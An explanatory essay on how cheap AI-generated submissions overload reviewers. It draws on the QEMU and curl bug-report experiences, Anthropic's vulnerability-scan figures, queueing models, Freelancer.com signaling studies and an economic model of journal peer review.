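# Why reviewing AI-generated work becomes the bottleneck, and how reviewers cope

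## What reviewing a piece of AI-produced work involves

A reviewer needs the right expertise to decide whether someone else's submission is true, useful or good enough. The submission might be a bug report or code change sent to a software project, a manuscript sent to a journal, or a contest entry. Producing a plausible submission used to take knowledge and time. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) argues that this effort worked as a rough filter on scientific papers, and that AI has weakened the filter without making papers comparably easier to verify. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, puts the cost of a fully machine-generated research paper at as little as $15.

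Much of the experience so far comes from software. In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose a change, called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the proposal and either merges it into the code or rejects it. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low quality or AI-generated. That category includes careful work that involved AI, so it is a poor measure of how much is wrong. People usually report security flaws, or vulnerabilities, to a project in writing, and some companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report real ones.

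### One bug report, from arrival to decision

QEMU is a free program that imitates a whole computer in software, so one machine can run another's operating system. In 2026, its developers received a report about migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one host to another. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, gives it as an example of what AI-written reports now look like. It was nearly 4,000 words long and included a test program built from scratch to tamper with the data in transit. After a good deal of reading, he found that its main point was that the receiving end aborts if someone feeds junk into the migration stream.

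For the receiver of a vulnerability report, the work starts with intake. Standard accounts of vulnerability handling, such as CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, begin earlier, with the sender's discovery and reporting. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between finders and vendors.) Until June 2026, QEMU's intake for security reports was an email address, and reports sent there went through a single volunteer. This became unsustainable as the number of reports rose. Reporters now use the ordinary bug tracker and set a confidentiality flag, so more of the project's members can share the sorting.

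The next step is triage, a quick first sort of reports into those to reject, those to examine further and those that are urgent. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* puts scope first because it is usually the easiest question to answer, and because nobody needs to check a report that would be out of scope even if true. QEMU, for example, leaves one of its main components, the TCG accelerator, outside its security boundary because its developers didn't write that code with security in mind. A real bug there may therefore not count as a vulnerability under the project's rules. Triagers also look for duplicates at this stage.

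The reviewer then checks the claim. CERT/CC treats a report as an assertion and advises replicating its main parts. The most useful attachment is a reproducer, a script or input that triggers the problem on the reviewer's own machine. Without independent confirmation, CERT/CC's analysts weigh signs of credibility. Exact version numbers, steps to follow and a described attack count in a report's favour, while raw tool output, exaggerated impact and rambling narrative count against it. Some of these signs have probably lost value. Bennée notes that AI agents now readily fill in the details QEMU's templates ask for, often adding a long analysis of the cause, and that slop has become harder to identify. A reproducer is more reliable than the other signs because the reviewer can run it.

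Even if the QEMU abort happens as described, someone has to decide how much it matters. Bennée says that it's hard to tell, that the text seems persuasive, and that a migration expert will probably have to look. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the industry foundation OpenSSF, which works on open-source security, lists four possible verdicts: intended behaviour, ordinary bug, feature request or vulnerability. Only a vulnerability goes on to a private fix, a CVE number (a public identifier for a known flaw) and an announcement. Even then, the flaw may never be fixed. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues concern code with too few maintainers, and Bennée expects that nobody will look at those issues again.

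Who does this work depends on the organisation. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes hiring a bounty platform, HackerOne, as an intermediary between the company's engineers and the public. In a small volunteer project, the same few people may do all the work.

| Stage | Company bug bounty, as at GitLab | Volunteer project, on OpenSSF's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The finder files a report on HackerOne's website | A small team, often the maintainers themselves, acknowledges it within a day or two |
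| Triage | HackerOne's triagers respond first; GitLab's security staff close duplicates | The same team sorts the report |
| Checking the claim | HackerOne's triagers validate it; GitLab's staff repeat the check if severity or impact is unclear | The team, with questions to the reporter or a specialist when in doubt |
| Judging importance | A GitLab security engineer scores severity and suggests a bounty, which colleagues approve | The team decides which of the four verdicts applies |
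| Repair and publication | GitLab's engineers write the fix; the issue becomes public 30 days after its release | Maintainers write the fix, sometimes with the reporter, and announce it |

### Which stages AI has made cheaper

AI saves the most work before intake, in finding flaws and writing them up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been using them to scan open-source projects. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress was once limited by finding vulnerabilities and is now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

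The 6,009 confirmations give a valid rate (the share of submissions whose main claim turns out to be true) of 94.2%. That is very high, but the figures are Anthropic's own, and it hired the firms. It also gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, so the rate may not hold for candidates that no firm has examined. "Valid" includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that the maintainer won't fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the firms' check, in some cases at their own request, which leaves the checking to them.

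In the middle stages the savings are smaller and less certain. QEMU's developers have experimented with language models that triage bugs and route them to the right person, but a human still assesses each one. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers said they use AI tools to help vet submissions, mostly to summarise a change or look for logic errors. Help Net Security reports that the respondents estimate AI saves them about half of the time they spend writing code and over 40% of the time they spend reviewing it. These estimates are self-reported and the savings shrink as tasks get harder, so they don't establish that review can nearly keep pace with writing. On the most complex tasks, about one developer in five says AI slows them down.

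AI helps with only part of the work of repairing bugs. A model can draft a patch, and Bennée asks people who have automated their bug-finding to send one, since a patch often makes the problem clearer than the surrounding text does. But the maintainer then has to judge the patch too. Anthropic wrote in May that high- and critical-severity bugs from its scans took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down its disclosures.

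### What makes checking expensive

Language models produce text that resembles what experts write, so fluency, correct terminology and orderly structure now cost almost nothing. None of these makes a claim true, and a reviewer who wants to know whether it is true has to look underneath them. Ma breaks that work into six components:

- identifying the central claims;
- locating the evidence for each one;
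- recovering the assumptions behind the argument, including those that the author never stated;
- checking that the evidence does support the claim;
- asking whether the methods suit the question;
- keeping track of the risks, limitations and contradictions that qualify the result.

Ma has scientific papers in mind, but the list roughly fits the QEMU report too. Finding the report's central claim in 4,000 words took a while. The evidence was the test program, which a developer can run. The assumption takes the most work to review. The attacker must already be able to tamper with the migration stream, and it isn't obvious, even after running the test program, what they would gain by making the receiving end abort. CERT/CC raises the same problem with reports that assume the attacker already has system privileges, and says the reporter needs to explain what else the attacker gains.

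Part of the effort of reviewing comes from how prose presents an argument. Ma argues that an author has in mind something like a network of claims that rest on evidence and on each other, and that writing turns this network into a sequence of sentences. The reader then has to rebuild it. Machine-written text may have had no network behind it, and the reader finds this out only by trying to reconstruct one. Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, as a map of claims, evidence and assumptions. A prototype exists, but Ma concedes that the benefit is still a hypothesis and that someone could generate a plausible-looking map as easily as a plausible paper.

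The author does this structuring at most once, while every reader who needs to rely on the work has to reconstruct it. In security work, for example, CERT/CC notes that each recipient of a case may need to validate the report independently. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* allows for three separate severity ratings of the same flaw, from the model that found it, the outside firm that reviewed it and the maintainer who has to fix it.

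Reviewers may not need to repeat a check if they trust whoever did it. GitLab's staff usually accept HackerOne's validation, which works because they know who did the checking. GitLab still suggests that an engineer who relied on it set aside time to reproduce the problem later, because that will help with validating the fix.

### Claims that are quick or slow to check

Some claims are hard to establish but easy to confirm. Finding a way to break into a program may take weeks, but a reviewer with a suitable test machine can run the finished exploit to see whether it works. Mathematics has a purer case in proofs written for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. The reviewer doesn't need to follow the reasoning, though someone should confirm that the formal statement matches what its author claims.

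Novelty, importance and maintainability have no such test. To know whether a result is new, a reviewer has to know what the field already contains. Importance depends on who would be affected and how badly. Maintainability, meaning how easily other people can understand and change a piece of code later, becomes fully clear only over years. Ma points out that a reviewer can often form a first impression of novelty and significance from an abstract, a figure and a sense of the field, and that validity is often more laborious to check in a prose paper. But a first impression of novelty, formed in minutes, settles little, so it is better to classify qualities by whether a procedure can settle them than by how quickly a reviewer can form a view.

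The same submission usually contains claims of both kinds. In the assessments that Anthropic published in May 2026, reviewers examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so they did not uphold the model's severity rating for nearly a third of the real flaws. A maintainer who checked only whether the flaws existed would have put several hundred less serious bugs at the front of the queue.

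False bug reports tend to take longer to review than true ones. A working reproducer shows almost at once that the bug exists. If the reproducer fails, it may be wrong, or the reviewer may have the wrong version or configuration. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026), a founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, says that obvious junk is quick to close and that the effort goes into plausible reports that take a skilled person an hour to rule out. He relays a similar figure from a talk on Microsoft's own queue, where establishing that a reported issue doesn't exist takes an engineer at least an hour.

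Kong and colleagues find that AI systems do best on structured, externally checkable tasks and worst on novelty and scientific judgement. If that holds, AI should help reviewers most with the claims that were already easiest to check.

### Two kinds of error and two ways of judging

A reviewer can pass bad work (false acceptance) or refuse good work (false rejection). Security teams have traditionally feared false rejection more. Ellis estimates that chasing a bogus report takes an hour, whereas turning away a real one leaves the flaw in place, teaches its finder that reporting isn't worth the trouble, and leaves the next finder free to do something worse with the flaw. CERT/CC likewise tells analysts to presume that a report is credible and work towards disqualifying it. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but he argues that teams built their queues around it on the assumption that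 plausible but wrong reports would be rare. Once such reports are common, giving each one the benefit of the doubt uses up the time needed for real ones.

Reviewers can judge work in two ways. They can read it and check whether the code or argument holds together, or they can make a behavioural check, which means running the work and observing the results without looking at how its author made it. Reading the QEMU report did not settle how important it was, because its text was so persuasive. Good prose has less effect on a behavioural check, but the check covers only what someone thought to test. Kong and colleagues cite generated code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm. When people need to judge many outputs in the same way, they can build an evaluation, a reusable set of tasks with a scoring method. The grader, which turns each output into a score, may be a program, a written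 rubric or another AI model.

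## How a review backlog forms

Reviewers fall behind when submissions need more hours of review than the reviewers have available. If λ (lambda) submissions arrive each week, each takes an average of t hours to review, and reviewers have C hours available each week, then the review load is λt hours a week, and λt/C is the ratio of that load to the available time. While this ratio stays above 1, the backlog grows. If it is below 1, reviewers can keep up on average, but submissions may still wait a long time.

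### Waiting with capacity to spare

Suppose a project has one reviewer, who has 40 hours a week for reviewing and needs 4 hours for the average submission, so she can review about 10 a week. Even if only nine arrive in an average week, a backlog can still form, because submissions arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. If she runs out of submissions in a quiet week, she can't save the unused hours for the busy week that follows.

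Queueing theorists call the simplest model of this situation M/M/1. In it, submissions arrive at random at a steady average rate, and one reviewer handles them in order. Many reviews are short and a few are very long, and nobody withdraws a submission, however long it waits. The mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(10 − λ) weeks, where 10 is the reviewer's average weekly capacity and λ is the average number of submissions that arrive each week.

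| Submissions a week (λ) | Share of reviewer time in use | Mean time to a decision | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 12 | 120% | No stable value | Grows by 2 a week |

At five submissions a week, a decision takes eight working hours on average, four of them spent waiting for the reviewer to start. At nine a week, it takes 40 working hours, 36 of them spent waiting. The wait is nine times as long, even though submissions haven't quite doubled and the reviewer works just as fast. At 12 a week, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing. After a year, she would have 104 unreviewed submissions, more than ten weeks of full-time work even if no more arrived.

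Spare capacity also determines how quickly a project recovers from a surge. If 20 extra submissions arrive at once, a reviewer who can handle ten a week clears them in about four weeks when the normal load is five a week, but needs about 20 weeks when it is nine. An automated scan can easily produce that many at once, which may be part of why some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures.

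The waiting times depend on the model's assumptions. At nine submissions a week, the mean time to a decision would fall from 1 week to 0.55 if every review took exactly four hours, and would rise if the occasional submission took several days to review. In either case, it would still increase steeply near full capacity, as long as submissions arrive irregularly.

### Less time for each submission

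Few backlogs grow for a year without anyone reacting. Reviewers who can't find more hours can spend less time on each submission. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) write that if a researcher can produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the average review time per manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was, unless institutions add screening or other resources for checking. In the invented project, 20 submissions a week would leave two hours for each review instead of the four it needs.

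Their figures suggest how large k has been so far in one field. Between January and August 2026, researchers posted 33.6% more mathematics papers on arXiv, a public repository for papers that journals may not yet have reviewed, than in the same months of 2025. The number of active authors rose by only 17.2%. If arXiv's moderators, who screen papers before posting, had the same total hours in both years, they would have had about three-quarters as much time for each mathematics paper. Nee and colleagues also compared mathematics with a weighted mix of other fields and found that the number of mathematics papers listed in 2026 was 11.9% higher than the comparison predicted. They treat AI as an explanation that fits the timing, but don't claim to know how much of the growth it caused.

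The 1/k figure is an average, and reviewers needn't spread their time evenly. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between 2021 and mid-2024. The average job drew 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert inferred from clicks and the order of the list that employers considered about 12 applications per job before the release and only about 17 afterwards.

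So employers looked at a few more applications and left most of the additional ones unread. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers getting around 60 applications within a few minutes. The site ranks applications mostly by the freelancer's reputation on it, so a newcomer's application is more likely to sit far down the list. No visible backlog forms, because the employer soon fills the job and moves on. The overload instead leads to false rejections of good applicants whom the employer never considered.

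### The cost of one valid finding

The formulas so far leave out the valid rate, which is the share of submissions that are valid. If a review takes t hours and the valid rate is v, reviewers spend t/v hours for each valid finding. With four-hour reviews, that is about 27 hours at a valid rate of 15% and 80 hours at 5%. The reviewer in the invented project would confirm three real bugs every two weeks at 15% and one at 5%. The valid rate in the bug bounty of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fell by roughly this much.

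If 5% of reports are valid, there are 19 false reports for each true one, and the reviewer spends 76 of the 80 hours on false reports. Faster rejection therefore saves much more time than faster confirmation. Ruling out each false report in one hour instead of four would cut the time per valid finding from 80 hours to 23, while confirming the true one in one hour instead of four would cut it only to 77. A working reproducer mostly speeds up confirmation. It saves time on false reports only if the project can turn away reports that lack one.

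The valid rate, v, doesn't appear in λt/C, so a project that receives mostly junk can still keep up if the junk arrives slowly enough. A project may also fall behind because its submissions have improved. Someone has to repair each real bug, and in a small project that is often the person who reviewed the report. If a repair takes r hours, the average submission requires t + vr hours of work.

Suppose five reports arrive every week, each takes four hours to check, and each valid one takes another ten hours to repair. If 5% are valid, the work takes 22.5 hours a week, which the reviewer can manage. If 90% are valid, it takes 65 hours, and she has 40. Each repaired bug now takes about 14 hours of work in total, down from 90, but the backlog grows and consists mostly of known flaws waiting for repair. The flaws were in the code before anyone reported them, so in one sense the project already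 had this work to do. But a reported flaw is harder to put off, because at least one outsider knows about it and others may be running the same scan.

Anthropic's scans of open-source code fit this pattern. Nearly all the findings that outside firms checked were real, but maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the unpatched flaws had no doubt been reported recently, so that figure understates the share that will eventually be patched.

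In software production more generally, gains in writing code also shrink before release. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers who had moved to autonomous coding agents made 180% more commits, or saved changes to code, but released only 30% more software. Bhati infers that the bottleneck has moved to review, testing and release. That is plausible, but review may not explain the whole gap, because some of the extra commits may have been smaller or gone into software that nobody intended to release.

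### Effort as a sign of quality

Making work easier to produce increases λ, the rate at which it arrives for review, and also makes triage harder. A theory that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973 explains why. An employer or reviewer who can't observe quality directly can still learn about it from an action that takes effort, provided it takes weak candidates more effort than strong ones.

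Suppose an accepted submission is worth 100 hours of work to its sender, and a careful-looking submission takes a strong sender 40 hours to prepare and a weak one 120. Only the strong sender finds it worthwhile, so the reviewer can treat careful preparation as a sign of quality. If AI cuts both times by nine-tenths, to 4 and 12 hours, the strong sender is still faster, but both find it worthwhile to submit. The reviewer then has more submissions to review and can no longer use careful preparation to tell the strong ones from the weak.

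Freelancer.com is an unusually good place to test this theory because it records how long each applicant spends on a proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals on nine criteria, giving most weight to evidence that the applicant had read the job post and understood the task. They marked down text that the applicant had also pasted into other applications. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a proposal scored higher, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully once hired. At that time, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

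By spring 2024, the same difference in tailoring was worth between $11 and $15. Proposals had become more tailored on average, though people spent less time writing them. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time. Tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job.

To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the earlier market and removed the written signal completely. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This was partly because employers had little other information to judge applicants by, since an applicant's visible record explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. More able freelancers also tended to have higher costs, so they did worse once applicants competed mainly on price.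 The total economic loss was small, at about 1%, because the employers who hired weaker freelancers also paid less.

The simulation is an extreme case in which no signal is left. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effect of the AI writing tool that the same site introduced in April 2023. They compared freelancers whose membership plans included the tool with those whose plans didn't, and also looked at the market as a whole. The correlation between a proposal's tailoring and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for proposals written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell them apart from the others. Employers gave more weight to reputation, and its correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

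Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. They call this result preliminary, and their data end five months after the launch. But the overall figures barely moved in Galdin and Silbert's longer data either, and the completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of its earlier level. So there is good evidence that the signal lost much of its value, but much weaker evidence that buyers ended up with worse work. The totals could still hide a change in who gets hired, because the shift towards reputation helps established freelancers at the expense of able newcomers. Maintainers who respond to a flood of pull requests by favouring people they already know would put able newcomers at the same disadvantage.

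### An editor who can't see quality

Employers on Freelancer.com can fall back on price, and they lose little by spending an hour on the wrong application. A journal editor has to allocate hours of expert attention that reviewers mostly give unpaid. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even if the editor always uses the best available rule, it may not make up for the lost signal, and the journal can end up establishing less knowledge as research gets easier to produce.

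The model has researchers, an editor and reviewers, who know different things:

1. Each researcher knows how good their own project is. The editor knows only how quality varies across researchers in general.
2. The editor can see a submission's scope, meaning how broad or ambitious it is. Scope is costly to produce, and a better project can make more of it.
3. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine work of each scope. Researchers in effect choose from a menu, on which each entry pairs a scope with a depth of review.
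4. Reviewers decide how many hours to offer before they know which papers they will get. They offer more when they expect an hour of reviewing to contribute more to science.

The editor aims to maximise verified value, the scientific contribution that review can be expected to establish. It increases with the project's quality, its scope and the depth of review. Researchers aim to maximise the verified value of their own work minus the resources they spend producing it. Broad papers take more time to review, even when the review is shallower.

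If the editor could see quality, she would divide the reviewers' hours so that one more hour would add the same value to any paper. She can't, so the menu has to give weak researchers a reason to choose the entry meant for them. With two kinds of researcher, this means a weak researcher must not gain more from the strong entry's review than the extra effort of producing that entry's scope would take away.

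If weak researchers would gain 3 by imitating strong ones but need 5 in extra effort to do it, they stay with their own menu entry. If AI cuts that extra effort to 1, imitation becomes worthwhile, and the editor has to change the menu. She can demand even greater scope for the strong entry, until imitation again takes more effort than it is worth. But reading broader papers takes reviewers hours they would otherwise spend establishing results. Or she can reduce the gain from imitation by giving strong papers a shallower review and weak papers a deeper one, but this takes reviewers away from the papers on which they would achieve most.

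Achim proves that as production costs approach zero, keeping any fixed gap between the entries eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. The editor has to narrow the gap, and in some cases her best option is to treat all researchers alike.

Once production is very cheap, a further fall in its cost cannot improve the results of the editor's best menu and may worsen them. The best menu at any later date in this period would also have been available to her at an earlier one. Imitation cost slightly more then, so the same menu would have deterred weak researchers from imitating strong ones at least as well, with the same reviewer hours and results. Her best menu at the earlier date must therefore have been at least as good. This argument fails while production is still expensive, because cheaper production then makes good projects worthwhile that researchers would otherwise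 have abandoned.

As each hour of reviewing achieves less, reviewers offer fewer hours, so the journal verifies even less. The size of this further loss depends on how quickly the burden of reviewing rises with hours and how much those hours affect the value verified. In a version of the model where the burden rises with the square of the hours, and 1% fewer hours means 0.5% less verified value, the cut in hours increases the initial loss by a third.

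Achim's general result is that, once technology passes some level, making research easier to produce cannot increase verified knowledge or reviewer hours. Both may level off if the editor ends up treating everyone alike. Achim needs further assumptions to show that they keep falling, chiefly that better research has an advantage in the reviewer time it takes when papers are broad and reviews are light.

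When the editor can observe quality, the result reverses. Nobody can pass for a stronger researcher, so the editor doesn't need to demand extra scope or move reviewers away from the best work. Making research easier to produce then only makes more of it worth doing, and verified knowledge and reviewer hours increase or stay the same. The loss in the model therefore comes from the editor's inability to observe quality rather than from more submissions, since the number of researchers is fixed and each submits one piece of work.

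Real journals may face both hidden quality and high volume. Achim cites a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which extra submissions strain reviewers and make their judgements less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, which encourages people to submit more of them.

The reversal suggests that making work easier to produce should do less damage where reviewers can easily check its quality. A bug report with a reproducer is easier to check than a theory paper, at least on whether the bug exists. Reviewers may still be unable to tell whether the bug matters, and a project that sorts reports by claimed severity is open to the same kind of imitation as the editor's menu.

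Several of the model's assumptions are more doubtful than its mathematics. It assumes that researchers want their contribution verified, so deeper review makes an entry on the menu more attractive. But many weak submitters want rewards such as a line on a CV or a bounty payment, and would rather avoid a close look. If so, deep review of ambitious work would help keep them away, and the editor could concentrate on strong papers without attracting imitators. The model also proves that a threshold exists without estimating where it lies, so it can't show whether any field has passed it. And a fall in verified knowledge needn't leave society worse off overall, since easier production also saves researchers' time.

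### If review gets cheaper as well

Achim presents his model as a formal version, for science, of a broader argument about the economy made in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026). That paper compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation costs fall as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while verification costs depend on human time and experience, and on how long mistakes take to show. As the gap widens, AI systems can do more and more work that would cost too much to check, and verification replaces intelligence as the limit on growth.

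They divide work according to these two costs. When a task is cheap to automate and affordable to verify, people can safely hand it to AI. They argue that this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since a user can judge the output in seconds. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company may still profit from using AI for them, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the cost of hidden errors. A shortage of verification may therefore reduce the share of output that anyone has good reason to trust without slowing output down.

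Both arguments depend on review remaining time-consuming. In Achim's main model, better technology makes papers easier to produce but leaves the time needed to review them unchanged. He also finds that if review improves, the journal establishes at least as much knowledge as before and reviewers offer at least as many hours. But that comparison assumes papers stay equally hard to produce, so it doesn't settle what happens when production and review improve together, as they have been doing in software.

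The queue formula gives a rough test for that case. If the number of submissions rises by a factor of k, review time per submission has to fall to 1/k of its old value to keep reviewers equally busy. The Linux Foundation survey estimates that AI saves about half of writing time and a little over 40% of reviewing time. If everyone used the time saved to write more, output would double while each review took about 60% as long as before, so the review load would rise by about a fifth. The reviewer in the invented project, who had 90% of her time in use and decided submissions in a week, would now need 108% of her time, and her backlog would grow without limit.

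This is only an illustration, since people may spend the saved time on something else, but it shows that review can get much faster and still fall behind. The result is also sensitive to the numbers chosen. If AI saved 55% of reviewing time and output still doubled, the reviewer would be at 81% and her queue would get shorter. The claim that verification must become the limit therefore depends on how fast the costs of producing and verifying work fall, and neither Achim nor Catalini and colleagues measure both.

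Which part of review gets faster also matters. Bhati cites systems at Google that check changes against coding practices and suggest edits in response to reviewers' comments as evidence that software can automate parts of review. Such tools can reduce t without assessing whether a change is a good idea. Bhati also asks what independent evidence is left if one model writes a change and another approves it. Catalini and colleagues go further, arguing that AI systems share blind spots, so using one to verify another may create false confidence. A reviewer that misses the same errors as the author shortens the wait by increasing false acceptance. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens, and the rate probably differs between checks that run the code and checks that only read it.

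The simple formulas treat C as fixed, but reviewer hours may also change. Reviewers often produce work themselves, and Achim notes that if the same researchers do both, a surge in submissions would draw them away from reviewing just as the load increases. Catalini and colleagues describe a slower effect. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine versions of it as beginners, and companies that automate the routine work hire fewer beginners, so the supply of experienced reviewers would shrink some years later. They argue for this effect but do not measure it, and they also expect AI to make training cheaper, which would work against the decline.

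## Bug bounties and the curl project's record

According to what the curl project has published, security reports overloaded its maintainers in two different ways, one soon after the other. In 2025, most of the reports were wrong. From March 2026, most pointed to a real problem of some kind, and the maintainers had even less time than before.

curl moves data over networks, either as a command-line program or as a library, libcurl, inside other software. Daniel Stenberg founded it almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. In *The pressure*, a post from spring 2026, Stenberg (2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. No company owns the project. He is also the source of nearly every figure on its reports, and hardly a neutral one, since he has to deal with them. But curl's policy is to publish each report once the team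 has finished with it, including the bad ones, so anyone can look up the cases he complains about.

### When most reports were wrong

curl opened its bounty in 2019. Six years later Stenberg, who posts on Mastodon as bagder, gave the totals. Out of 520 reports, the team had confirmed 78 as vulnerabilities, classed 104 as ordinary bugs and marked 11 as "AI slop". The valid rate was therefore 15%, and nearly two-thirds of the reports identified no problem at all, at a time when the team had recognised very few as AI slop. The team could live with that. Fewer than two reports arrived in an average week, and on the day of the post the queue was empty.

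In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a demonstration, setup instructions and output from a debugger. In a talk at the FOSDEM conference, Stenberg admitted that he wasted far too much time on it (Brockmeier, *Open source security in spite of AI*, 2026). The supposedly faulty function did not exist. Stenberg's slides for the talk (2026) add that the crash never happened and that the debugger session was made up. The fake report contained exact technical detail, which is one of the signs of credibility that CERT/CC tells its analysts to look for.

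Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities by early July. He classed about 20% as AI slop. The remaining three-quarters or so were neither valid nor obviously machine-made, though he suspected AI in many of them too. In slides from February 2026, he put slop at 30% to 70% of submissions and said the exact rate was hard to assess. The share of valid reports is more reliable because it doesn't depend on guessing how someone wrote a report.

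The curl project received 181 reports in 2025, up from 86 the year before, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 2 January 2026. At a valid rate of 5%, about nine of them were real vulnerabilities, compared with the bounty's previous average of 13 a year. The number of reports that were not vulnerabilities more than doubled, from about 74 a year to about 172.

Each report took three or four of the security team's seven members half an hour to three hours apiece. That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per valid finding at the 2025 rate of valid reports. The team had received eight reports in the week before Stenberg wrote *Death by a thousand slops*. He could spend three hours on a report and still have time for other work, but some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl.

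In an email of 20 December 2025, he counted twelve HackerOne submissions in one week, none of them confirmed. In January, seven arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs and took a long time to handle, but he wrote in an email of 16 January 2026 that none was a vulnerability.

AI also helped the project during the same months. Two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, ran AI-based analysers on curl's code and sent in the results. Stenberg wrote on 17 October 2025 that the team had worked through all 809 potential issues and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120. About 85% of these findings were therefore also wrong, or at least not worth acting on, but he was still pleased with the analysers. This is probably partly because the findings came as a list of possible faults, so the team didn't have to treat each one as a security emergency. The project also knew who had sent the list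 and could work with them to improve the next one.

### Forms, bans and ridicule

In May 2025 the project began asking every reporter whether they had used AI. Stenberg announced that anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions to prove that a thinking person was involved, and that the team would ban anyone who sent slop (quoted in Willison, 2025). The question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Bans worked no better, because a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but Stenberg found that this worried only people who had a reputation there to lose.

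Public shaming had some effect. Stenberg posted links to the worst reports and mocked them, until one reporter told him he had ruined their professional life. He thought this was exaggerated, since he knew the person only by an alias. In his January email he still defends ridicule as one of the better ways to get the message across, but concedes that the reporter may be a teenager who made one mistake.

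All three measures relied on reporters having something to lose, but a new HackerOne account was free and a new report took almost no effort. Brockmeier reports that the bounty paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. By early 2026, Stenberg estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was valid. At that rate, even the minimum reward makes an average report worth about $17 to $25 to its sender. A careless report is worth less, but it may still seem worth sending if it takes only five minutes to produce.

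*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the programme would stop on 31 January 2026. By July 2025 it had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each, a low price for flaws in such widely used software. Reviewing the reports was a greater burden than paying the bounties.

The effect of ending the payments is hard to isolate because curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. On 4 February, early data suggested little difference. By the end of the month, only eight reports had come in, one of them a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email of 27 February 2026. But GitHub was poorly suited to handling the reports. The team could not publish invalid reports clearly marked as such, label slop for its statistics, hold a discussion hidden from the reporter, or block a user directly from within a report. In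 *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the switch a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne from 1 March, still without a reward.

New reports arrived as soon as the old inbox reopened, so some of the quiet in February probably came from the change of address. The volume soon passed every earlier level even though curl no longer offered a bounty, so the money did not explain it. At FOSDEM, an audience member described a project that had never paid a bounty and had still seen security reports rise by 600%.

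### When most reports were right

The reports changed in March. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports were now confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly above the pre-AI level. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and by late spring at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, such as long, detailed duplicates that people would not have written independently.

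Ending the bounty may have driven off people who submitted guesses in the hope of being paid. Better models probably mattered more, since maintainers of other projects noticed the same improvement at about the same time, and not all of them had just cancelled a bounty. The form, the bans and the ridicule probably contributed little, because curl had been using them for months while the share of valid reports fell.

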